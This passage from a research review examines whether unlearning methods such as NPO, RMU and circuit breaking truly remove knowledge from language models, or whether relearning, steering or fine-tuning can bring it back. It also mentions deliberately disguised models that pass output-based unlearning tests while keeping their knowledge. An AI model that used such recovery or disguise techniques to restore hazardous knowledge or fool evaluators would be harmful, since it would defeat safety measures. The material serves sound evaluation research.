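The model cannot learn the forgotten abstracts and code from unrelated text, so the ability behind the 65.7% accuracy must have survived unlearning in some form. But that ability may be mostly general. Accuracy is presumably the share of words predicted correctly, and a model that had never seen a particular abstract would still predict many of its words. Comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten texts would show how much of the 65.7%, or of the 75.9% from the retain set, depends on having seen them. Without that comparison, these experiments show only that a collapsed language model can be repaired, not that specific knowledge survived.

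The irreversible cases are ambiguous too, because relearning sometimes made the model worse. After six unlearning requests at the highest learning rate, gradient ascent combined with retain-set training left Yi-6B with 77.0% accuracy on the forget set. Relearning on the same data lowered this to 61.6%, and accuracy on school maths problems fell from 37.8% to 7.3%. Xu and colleagues list the relearning results under the same learning rates as the unlearning. If relearning also used those rates, a rate high enough to badly damage the model during unlearning could also have kept it from recovering. Relearning at a lower rate would test this.

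A developer would want unlearning to remove the forget set permanently without causing damage elsewhere. Xu and colleagues report a possible example using WAGLE, a method that updates only influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after relearning on unrelated text, but accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points. The relearning used none of the forget set, whereas a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. They describe the result as only "seemingly irreversible".

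They explain the different outcomes by modelling unlearning as a change to every layer's weights. If two layers each multiply their input by 1 and unlearning adds e to both weights, the combined output becomes (1 + e)² = 1 + 2e + e² times the input. When e is 0.01, the e² term is negligible and each layer's change acts almost separately. When e is 1, the e² term makes up a third of the total change. In a deep network, such interactions can distort the representations badly. This explains the larger drift, but it does not show that later training could not undo it.

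If this argument is right, weight distance from the original model might predict resistance to relearning. Xu and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of requests, which affect that distance, but did not report the distance. They cite *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025), which uses weight-space regularisation, a constraint on the weights, to address the return of forgotten classes in image classifiers. However, the size of a weight change is an imperfect guide to internal change. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the weights can move a long way while the network computes exactly the same function.

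### Which layers change

Averaging over all layers can hide which layers unlearning changes. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) compared models layer by layer. They translated the TOFU questions about invented authors from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on all 200 authors, then trained them to forget 1% of those authors, mainly using direct preference optimisation with "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

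The researchers ran each question through the original and unlearned models and, at each layer, computed the cosine similarity between the two models' activation vectors at the end of the question. The vectors stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. This held both for questions in English, the language used for unlearning, and for questions in the other languages. Even unrelated questions give high cosine similarities in these models, so the researchers relied on the trend across layers rather than the absolute values.

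In another analysis, Xiang and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions with the most variation. For Chinese questions, activations from the original and unlearned models formed clearly separate groups as early as layer 10. This is compatible with the high cosine, since a small shift shared by all the questions can separate the groups on such a plot without lowering the cosine much. So the high cosine does not mean that unlearning left the early layers unchanged.

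The plots also included the base model, which had not learned about any of the authors. The unlearned model did not return to the base model's activations, and Xiang and colleagues take this as support for the view that the knowledge remains. This inference is weak, because a retrained model would know the retained 99% of the authors and so would probably also differ from the base model.

Their steering experiment is better evidence that the knowledge remained. They made a copy of the original model forget a different group of authors and averaged the resulting change in activations at each layer. This gave one direction per layer that reflected the general effect of unlearning. They then subtracted a multiple of these directions from the first unlearned model's activations while it answered questions about the authors it had been trained to forget. This recovered about 50% of the lost performance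 in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random directions of the same strength recovered much less.

The main problem with copying activations from the original model is that they can supply the answer along with the feature. This method avoids that problem. The researchers derived the steering directions from questions about other authors and applied the same directions to every question, so the directions could not contain the individual answers. The unlearned model must still have encoded many of those answers. The percentages describe a worst case, because the researchers chose the steering strength using the forgotten questions.

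Unlearning in one language also suppressed answers in another. A version of Qwen that had learned about the authors in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 on Turkish questions about the authors to be unlearned, but only 11 on English ones. Unlearning those authors in English reduced its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in both languages reach shared internal representations, and that unlearning adds a signal that suppresses answers in either language. They found similar patterns with gradient ascent and NPO.

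### Between the original and unlearned weights

Researchers who have not saved checkpoints can construct models between the original and the unlearned one by mixing their weights. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, did this with

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_original + tθ_unlearned,

where θ stands for all the weights and t runs from 0 to 1. They evaluated 16 models along each such path.

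During unlearning, the models often behaved much like the original for a long stretch and then forgot quickly. On MUSE, a benchmark based on books and news articles, the models' word-for-word reproduction of the forgotten text declined before their ability to answer questions about it. On TOFU, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones declined before the benchmark's broader measure of forgetting improved. Cheng and Amiri conclude that models first stop reproducing the text and only later forget more deeply.

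The order could arise without two separate stages. If the probability of each correct word falls from 99% to 95%, the probability of reproducing 50 words exactly falls from about 61% to 8%, while a one-word answer remains 95% likely. Overlap scores can show a similar effect, because one wrong word can change the rest of a passage. TOFU's broader measure, a p-value from a statistical test for a difference between two distributions, can stay near zero while the distributions move closer together, then rise steeply when they almost match.

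Cheng and Amiri's intermediate models are also not training checkpoints. Training follows a curved path through the space of weights, and may never pass near the midpoint of the straight line between its ends. The intermediate models therefore show how behaviour varies between two models, but not the order in which it changed during unlearning. Cheng and Amiri also measured only outputs, so "deeper" forgetting here means a change in answers to questions, not in features.

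They drew a second line between the weights of the retrained and unlearned models. Earlier research by Lubana and co-authors found that two networks tend to rely on similar mechanisms if performance stays smooth along the straight line between their weights. A barrier, where performance is worse than a steady transition between the two models would give, suggests different mechanisms. Most unlearning methods had barriers on the forgetting measures, even when the unlearned and retrained models performed about equally well on retained knowledge. Only the NPO model connected smoothly to the retrained model.

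This is the closest that Cheng and Amiri come to asking whether unlearning leads to the retrained model, and the evidence is indirect. Models unlearned with gradient ascent connected smoothly on the forget set to models from every other unlearning method, which Cheng and Amiri interpret as a sign of shared mechanisms. But gradient ascent has no term to protect other abilities, so it can destroy a model's ability to answer anything. A path from a model that has forgotten selectively to one that has collapsed could stay at low forget scores throughout, and so appear smooth, even though the two models have little in common.

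### Changes that unlearning did not need

Some of the internal change during an unlearning run may be unnecessary for forgetting. To test this, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, saved checkpoints from several unlearning methods and repaired a copy of each one, moving it back towards the original model while trying to preserve the forgetting. The run itself continued from the unrepaired checkpoint, so comparing each checkpoint with its repaired copy shows how much of the change up to that step could be undone.

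They measured internal change on text unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. At one layer, they kept only the directions that matter most for retained abilities, then computed

D = 100 · √(average ‖P(h − h₀)‖² / average ‖Ph₀‖²),

where h and h₀ are the activations of the altered and original models, and P selects those directions. If the original's selected activations have a typical length of 10 and unlearning moves them by 2, D is 20. The repairs generally reduced D and left forgetting largely unchanged, although the gain in retained performance varied between methods. Chen and colleagues call the reversible part recoverable drift.

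They then developed an unlearning method based on this finding. It first edits the weights to weaken the target knowledge, then trains the model to match the original model's predictions on other text. During this training, a constraint limits how much more likely each forgotten answer is after its own question than after a similar question about something else. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, where the original model scored 68.4%.

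| Version | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Edits only | 29.2% | 57.9% |
| Edits and constrained repair | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| Edits and unconstrained repair | 44.6% | 64.8% |

Constrained repair recovered more than half of the lost MMLU accuracy without weakening the forgetting. Repair without the constraint raised MMLU accuracy by only one more point and brought back much of the hazardous knowledge, even though it used text on other subjects. The edits alone had therefore left that knowledge partly recoverable.

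The constraint applies only to outputs. Training a model to resemble the original could restore forgotten features in the middle layers while the later layers keep the answers improbable, and D would not detect this because it excludes text about the forgotten knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested the final models by fine-tuning them on harmless data for 32 steps. The version with the constraint kept 70% of its forgetting, the version without it kept 48%, and RMU kept 62%. The forgetting held up fairly well, but the 30% that was lost could mean that some knowledge had only been suppressed.

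D also uses the original model as the ideal on unrelated text, which is reasonable if retraining would hardly change the representations of that text. If retraining would change them, as it did when Kim and colleagues removed hundreds of bird-like classes, a repair that brings D to zero would overcorrect.

### Following one feature across checkpoints

Layer averages such as D do not show what happens to individual features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes how features change when a network learns one task after another and gets worse at the earlier ones. This forgetting is unwanted in continual learning, but the same changes could also occur in unlearning.

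They represent each feature by a vector whose direction and length show how a layer encodes it. Further training can rotate this vector or change its length. If φᵢ is the vector of feature i, its allocated capacity is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all the features in the layer, including i itself. Capacity measures how cleanly a later layer could read the feature. Take two features of length 1. If they are at right angles, each has a capacity of 1. If one rotates until their dot product is 0.6, its capacity drops to 1/(1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.74. If it then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops further, to about 0.41, because the other feature now drowns it out.

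Lost capacity limits how much of a feature any later layer can recover. But a feature can also rotate without overlapping others. It then keeps its full capacity, while the later layers still read from the old direction. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and updating the later layers can reverse it. In unlearning, this would be a form of suppression. If the feature's vector instead shrank to zero, the layer would no longer encode the feature.

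Their toy model also predicts which features are likely to change. A feature that is inactive in the new task receives no gradient and stays the same, unless the optimiser includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights. The features that change most are those that are active in both tasks but support conflicting answers. By analogy, unlearning should most affect features that are active on forget examples, including any that the model also uses for retained examples. This is consistent with Dolgova and Stich's finding that unlearning the digit 9 also damaged the model's handling of similar digits.

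A crosscoder with a separate decoder for each checkpoint can track how a trained network's representations change. Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to trace features in a vision transformer that learned the CIFAR-10 classes in stages.

For an unlearning run, the decoder vector of feature i at checkpoint t would be dᵢ,ₜ. Its length shows how strongly that checkpoint encodes the feature, and its cosine with dᵢ,₀ shows how far the feature has rotated from its direction in the original model. Suppose a feature for one person's birthplace has lengths of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 at three successive checkpoints, and cosines of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. If the model stops naming the city at the second checkpoint, rotation is a more likely cause than the small drop in length. Rotating the feature back and checking whether the model names the city again would test this.

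Adding decoders for several retrained models would show whether the feature is approaching the strength it has after retraining. Neither Masip and colleagues nor the unlearning studies above trained such a crosscoder on checkpoints saved during unlearning.

The crosscoder can represent a feature that rotates or fades across checkpoints, but not one that starts to respond to different inputs, because all the checkpoints share one activation per feature. It would have to split that feature into two, which could look like one feature disappearing as another emerges. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly identical, so the bias towards shared features could hide a small change that affects only a few people. Training the crosscoder on text from the forget set would help here too, as would spacing checkpoints more closely around the point where the model stops giving the answers.

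## Testing the measurements on language models with known knowledge

The studies so far use linear probes, the logit lens and relearning to judge unlearned models whose internal state nobody knows for certain. If a probe doesn't detect a fact, the model may have lost it or the probe may have missed it. Kaleem therefore tested these measurements on language models whose training history shows whether they contain the facts, lack them, or contain them but don't output them.

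### Building the known cases

Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each of them one of twelve birth cities. The forget set covers 48 of them and the retain set 60. No model learned about the other 48, who serve as controls. Each city's name is a single token in both models' vocabularies, so the probes, the logit lens and the model's answers all involve the same choice among twelve cities.

The base models were GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million parameters, 28 layers). Kaleem made the original models by fine-tuning each base model on the 108 people in the forget and retain sets until it named almost every city correctly. He trained the retrained models from the same base models for the same number of epochs, but only on the 60 retained people.

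To make models that hide the facts, Kaleem applied NPO to the original model with its lower layers frozen, so only the upper layers could change. The frozen layers were the first 11 or 9 in GPT-2 and the first 27 or 21 in Qwen3. For any input, they compute exactly what they compute in the original, so any trace of the facts there must still be present. In Kaleem's logit-lens readings, the correct city is still readable in the frozen layers and disappears only in the layers above. This is evidence that the frozen layers carry the city itself, and not only the person's name for the upper layers to use in looking it up.

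Unlearning for longer usually causes more forgetting and more damage, so comparing a lightly unlearned model with a heavily unlearned one would confuse the two. Kaleem compared models at a matched operating point, the earliest checkpoint that met three conditions:

- The model names the correct city for at most 15% of the forgotten people.
- Its accuracy on the retained people is at least 80% of the original's.
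- Its perplexity on ordinary sentences is at most 1.2 times the original's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower values are better.

### Comparing scores person by person

Each measurement gives every forgotten person a score, such as the log-probability of the correct city at some layer. Kaleem compared each model's scores with those of a retrained model using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person's score in the tested model is higher than a randomly chosen person's score in the retrained model, with ties counting as half.

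Suppose three people have scores of −2, −5 and −9 in the tested model and −6, −8 and −10 in the retrained one. The tested model has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9 ≈ 0.78. A value of 0.5 means the measurement does not distinguish the two models, and a value below 0.5 means scores are generally lower in the tested model.

Comparing one retrained model with the other two shows how far AUROC can differ from 0.5 because of retraining variation alone. On GPT-2, AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.56 for every measurement Kaleem could check this way. On Qwen3, the range was similar for answers, probes and the highest logit-lens reading in the middle layers, but wider (0.37 to 0.63) for the log-probability of the answer.

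The table gives the AUROC for the models with frozen layers, which still hold the facts.

| Measurement | GPT-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions worded as in training | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Answers to reworded questions | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, highest reading in the middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 |

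The models' answers hardly distinguish hidden facts from absent ones, but all three internal or recovery-based measurements do. Kaleem compared the gain from relearning with the gain from fine-tuning on people the model had never learned about.

The operating point almost guarantees the result in the first row. If a model either knew or did not know each person's city, regardless of how the question was worded, AUROC would equal 0.5 plus half the difference in accuracy, so accuracy of at most 15% would keep AUROC at or below 0.575. The result for reworded questions is more informative because the operating point does not restrict those answers.

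### Probes against relearning

Kaleem then applied the measurements to ordinary NPO, gradient difference and RMU, but few of these runs reached the operating point. On GPT-2, only two of the three NPO runs did. On Qwen3, RMU barely reached it, with 14.9% forget accuracy and 1.195 times the original perplexity, after Kaleem extended training from 600 to 1,500 steps. NPO on Qwen3 initially failed at every learning rate. After Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35, all three runs qualified, although one also met the stricter limit. Gradient difference failed on both models.

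| Measurement (AUROC) | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, highest reading in the middle layers | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probes and the relearning test gave conflicting results about whether the facts were removed. On Qwen3, probes recovered the city for 11% to 17% of the forgotten people after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% in the retrained model, which suggests that the facts were gone. Probe accuracy on the retrained model was close to chance, unlike on the retrained image classifiers of Yong and colleagues. However, fine-tuning on some of the forgotten people improved the answers about the others, which suggests that the facts were still there.

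The evidence for this disagreement is strongest for RMU, where the two AUROCs are about 0.5 and 0.82. For NPO on Qwen3, the relearning values fall within the range of the probe values. With 48 people in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so values of 0.58 to 0.61 are only weak evidence of a difference in any one run.

Kaleem's stronger claim about NPO relies on a measure rescaled so that the retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1. NPO on Qwen3 scores between 0.01 and 0.11 for a probe at layer 21 and between 0.70 and 0.84 for relearning. But RMU scores 3.2 for relearning, which would mean it relearns three times as much as the original. The original already answers nearly all the questions correctly, so it has little room to improve and makes a poor upper reference point. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the original and retrained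 models barely differ. The relearning comparison also used only one retrained model.

### Why both results can hold

A probe tests whether a fact can be read from a model's activations. Relearning also depends on the weights, which can store a link that currently has no effect on the activations being probed. Suppose a unit inside one layer responds to people born in Vienna, and its output normally makes "Vienna" more likely. If unlearning reduces the unit's output weights to zero, the layer's output no longer carries any information about Vienna for a probe to detect. But the unit still responds to the same people, so a training step on one of them raises its output weights again, which also brings back "Vienna" for the others.

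Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove an extreme version of this. They construct a model whose representation contains no information about the correct labels, so even a perfect decoder could not beat guessing. One step of training still restores the model's performance, because the information in a representation describes only the current model, while relearning speed depends on how the outputs respond when the weights change.

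The RMU result on Qwen3 has a simpler explanation. Kaleem's version trained only part of layers 18 to 20, counting from zero, and disrupted the activations at layer 21. The 18 layers below were identical to the original's, as in the models with frozen layers. Kaleem's probe results for RMU come from layer 21 and the last layer, both above the trained layers. A logit-lens AUROC of 0.76 in the middle layers suggests that part of the answer was still readable there. The probes show that the answer no longer reaches the upper layers in readable form, which is compatible with suppression.

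The informal 2024 research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reached a similar conclusion about RMU. It says the method adds a lot of noise to the activations when a prompt concerns hazardous knowledge, and reports that an intervention to remove the noise mostly restored coherent answers. Such noise could make a probe fail even if the knowledge is still in the model.

NPO on GPT-2 needs a different explanation, because every layer could change and probes were near the retrained level at every layer Kaleem tested. Kaleem suggests that the weights may have stayed close to the original solution even though the activations no longer carried a linear signal. Another possibility is that a nonlinear trace remained. The type of probe also matters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while a decoder that generates free text still recovers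 the content from its hidden layers. The decoders in that study started from the unlearned model's own output layer, whereas Kaleem's probes had to learn the twelve cities from a small number of people.

Kaleem's relearning test is still better evidence of stored knowledge than relearning speed alone, because it tests the model on people who are absent from the fine-tuning data. Most of the experiments by Xu and colleagues don't do this.

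### Answers less likely than after retraining

In Kaleem's comparison, every unlearned model gave people's true birth cities a far lower probability than the retrained model did, with AUROCs of 0.10 to 0.17. This pattern, called over-suppression, would not be expected in a model that had never learned where those people were born.

Kaleem measured log-probability in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. The retrained GPT-2 model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01%. An even spread over the twelve cities would have given −2.5, so the model probably assigned a high probability to a wrong city for most people. After NPO, the averages were −33 and −36.

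General damage could also lower the probability, so Kaleem measured the same drop for the control people, whom no model had learned about.

| Model | Drop for control people (nats) | Further drop for forgotten people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, lower layers frozen | 10–14 | 9–23 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 16–17 | 8–10 |
| Qwen3, lower layers frozen | 13–21 | 39–44 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10–15 | 13–32 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1 | 7 |

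The further drop was statistically significant for every unlearned model. General damage explained more than half of the effect for NPO on GPT-2 but almost none of it for RMU.

The test needs only output probabilities, but it compares them with those of a retrained model, and training that model usually takes the most compute. Comparing people the model was made to forget with invented people it has never encountered removes the need for a retrained model, at least for facts as uniform as these.

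Over-suppression might also reveal the fact that unlearning was meant to remove. If the true city is less likely than the other eleven for the same person, someone could identify it by picking the least likely city. The model's outputs would then still encode the link between the person and the city, so the fact would not have been removed even though probes failed to find it. Kaleem's figures do not establish this, because NPO might have lowered the probability of all twelve cities for forgotten people. Comparing the probabilities of the twelve cities for each person would show whether the true city is the least likely.

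### Why distance in activations is a poor test

In an earlier, unpublished version of the study, Kaleem used a simpler test, the drift ratio. This is how far unlearning moves the activations for forgotten people, divided by how far it moves those for control people. A ratio of at least 1.5 counted as a change specific to the forget set. On models with known knowledge, the test produced both false positives and false negatives.

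For a clear case of removal, Kaleem used LEACE, a procedure that changes activations so that no linear classifier can use them to predict a given property. After LEACE, probe accuracy was 0% at every layer, but the drift ratio on GPT-2 was only 1.08 to 1.40, so the test did not detect the removal. On Qwen3, the test detected the removal from layer 21 upward but not at layers 14 and 19.

A Qwen3 model also passed the test, with a ratio of 1.60 at the last layer, even though its first 27 layers still held the facts. The ratio was 2.9 to 3.4 for RMU but only 1.04 to 1.24 for NPO, although probes gave similar results for both methods.

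The ratio fails because it measures only the size of a change, not what the change removes. Suppose the activations have a typical length of 20, and a component of length 1 encodes the city. Erasing that component removes the city but moves the activations by only 1. If the model also guesses a city for control people, the same operation moves their activations by about as much, so the ratio is close to 1. Adding one fixed vector of length 10 to the activations of forgotten people gives a much larger ratio, but the differences between those activations stay the same, so a probe could still read the cities.

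Kaleem's tests are the most direct check of these measurements on language models, but they come from a single-author preprint on two small models, with facts that are one word piece long. Freezing layers is also only one way to hide a fact, and a probe that works well here might miss information that another method scattered across all the layers. Even the basic accuracy figures were easy to get wrong. In the unpublished version, a padding error made the original GPT-2 model appear to know only 38% of the facts about forgotten people, when it knew all of them.

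### Matching the retrained model on familiar wordings

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, also used invented facts and matched retrained models, but compared the models' outputs rather than their features. They tested nine language models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using five seeds for each, which gave 45 cases. In each case, they taught a model four facts to be forgotten later and four to be retained, mixed with ordinary text. The retrained model went through the same training sequence without the four facts to be forgotten. They produced 820 unlearned models using several unlearning methods and settings.

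A common test of unlearned models measures how closely their output probabilities match the retrained model's on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that models that did well on this test often retained the facts they were meant to forget. On new wordings, their loss (negative log-probability) on the correct answers was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts the model had never learned, which makes the correct answers about 17 times as likely. Methods that train on the facts to be forgotten often suppressed only the wordings in their training loss, and 77% to 87% of the models they produced retained detectable knowledge.

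This result is the opposite of over-suppression, although Kaleem describes the two as the same phenomenon. Yang and Yeung's 2.82 nats mean that the answer is too likely, which indicates leftover knowledge, whereas in Kaleem's models the answer is too unlikely. Yang and Yeung do report over-suppression in another comparison, where gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far beyond the retrained level. Both errors could occur in one model if unlearning made an answer too unlikely for the trained wordings but left it too likely for others. An evaluator should therefore check for deviations in both directions and on wordings that unlearning did not use.

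To check whether a deviation is larger than the variation between retrained models, Yang and Yeung retrained three models for one case from each family. They compared the models' losses on individual facts and took the 90th percentile of the gaps. This value ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93.

Retrained models vary more in some families than in others, which affects how many unlearned models seem acceptable. Yang and Yeung allowed each model to deviate from the expected levels by as much as retrained models in its family varied, and 38 of the 820 passed. Of these, 29 belonged to the Qwen family, where retraining varied most. When they applied the smallest allowance of any family to all the models, only four passed. Noisier retraining therefore makes the test easier to pass, and three retrained models per family give only a rough estimate of the noise.

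The researchers also tested their criteria on models whose knowledge was already known. At first, they required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on retained facts and set a similar limit on damage after relearning. The retrained model met all the requirements in only one of 45 cases. Even the original model, which had learned the retained facts, usually had a loss above 0.5 nats on them. Without this check, the researchers might have blamed the unlearning methods for missing a threshold that no model in the experiment could reasonably meet.

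### Detecting leftover knowledge without retraining

Yang and Yeung also tested for leftover knowledge without a retrained model. They measured how much an unlearned model's loss on the forgotten facts had changed since before it learned them, and compared that with the change for similar facts it never learned. If the loss fell by 3 nats for the forgotten facts but by only 0.5 for the others, the difference would suggest leftover knowledge. Subtracting the change for the facts it never learned corrects for much of the effect of general damage to the model.

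The test needs enough comparison facts to be able to produce a significant result. With four forgotten and four comparison facts, there are 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70. After correcting for 20 candidate models, Yang and Yeung needed a p-value of 1/400 or less, so no result with four comparison facts could have been significant. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, which is below that threshold.

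With this larger set, the test correctly flagged the original model in all 45 cases and passed the retrained model in 44. The test only detects answers that are too likely, so an unlearned model can pass without resembling a retrained one. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, 28% were statistically equivalent to the never-learned level within 0.93 nats. Some models that Yang and Yeung had deliberately disguised also passed all of the researchers' output-based tests, although the models' knowledge was intact.

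The method is also unsuitable when a model can guess the forgotten facts from what it retains. On TOFU, the retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, while the loss on comparison questions was around 8, so the test flagged every unlearned model. Answers about TOFU's invented authors follow a familiar style, which makes many of them easy to predict. This is a reason to be cautious about any TOFU experiment that treats a likely answer as proof of memory without comparing the result with a retrained model.

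Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) considered retraining a language model without a concept too expensive. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, they instead tested ten ordinary models, treating TOFU's invented authors as unknown to them and Harry Potter as known. For each question, they subtracted the activations for an anonymised version from those for the original wording. The resulting vectors pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and in scattered directions for the invented authors. This difference separated the two subjects in all ten models.

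This is a weaker test than Kaleem's because the two subjects differ in more than whether the model has learned them. Kaleem compared the same 48 people across models, so differences between people or questions could not explain the results. Peleg and colleagues' main comparison also did not include a model that stored a fact but did not output it. After unlearning, more scattered vectors were associated with less recovery of the knowledge when the prompt included examples, but the direction of this relationship depended on the recovery method. Their measure may be useful for comparing models, but a high value is not yet evidence that knowledge was removed.

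### Pretraining on filtered data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest thing to a retrained model for hazardous knowledge. The researchers pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion word pieces, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

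They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method changes the activations for unwanted text while trying to preserve the others. A second version added latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to resist these perturbations. The collection includes an original, an approximately retrained and an unlearned model, all more than ten times the size of Kaleem's. The model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, gives the models' accuracy on the biology questions from WMDP and on MMLU.

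| Model | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Unfiltered, both methods | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

The filtered model scores at chance (25%) when it is given one option at a time but well above chance when it is given all four, perhaps because general knowledge helps it eliminate some options. The model unlearned with circuit breaking has lower multiple-choice accuracy than the filtered model. If the filtered model is the right reference, the unlearned model has lost something that a model trained without the data would still have.

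Two other results suggest that filtering and circuit breaking leave models in different internal states. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still showed no gain in hazardous knowledge. Circuit breaking therefore seems to leave the knowledge in the model. The filtered models could also use a passage containing the answer when it appeared in the prompt, but circuit breaking impaired this ability.

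The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to the missing knowledge, but Rosati and colleagues dispute this. They altered the published models' weights without changing the outputs, and found that this could speed up or slow down relearning. After 293 training steps, an altered filtered model answered the training questions as accurately as the unfiltered one (69%). A different alteration made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one.

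Their experiment was much shorter than the original and used three runs for each condition. On questions outside the training set, the altered filtered model still scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, so filtering may have had some effect that the alteration did not cancel. But the experiment does show that relearning speed depends on more than knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained on filtered data and interleaved gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained only on filtered data to reach an unfiltered model's loss on that subject. A model can therefore learn a subject more slowly than one that was never trained on it, so unusually slow relearning is also a difference from a retrained model.

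No published study appears to have compared the internal features of the filtered models with those of unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues leave open what the two kinds of ignorance look like inside a model, and EleutherAI suggests using the models for model diffing and for comparing unlearning with filtering. Researchers could train a crosscoder on the unfiltered, filtered and circuit-broken models, or copy activations between them, as Lee and colleagues did with smaller models.

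The filtered model would be an imperfect reference for this comparison. The strong filter also removed harmless biology text that used the listed terms, so a feature missing from the filtered model is not necessarily hazardous. The filter may have missed some relevant text too. The published collection includes models trained with filters of different strengths, but not several seeds for the same filter, so it cannot be used to estimate directly how much retrained models vary. EleutherAI provides 101 checkpoints from each pretraining run but none from circuit breaking, so following features during unlearning would require repeating the circuit breaking and saving checkpoints.
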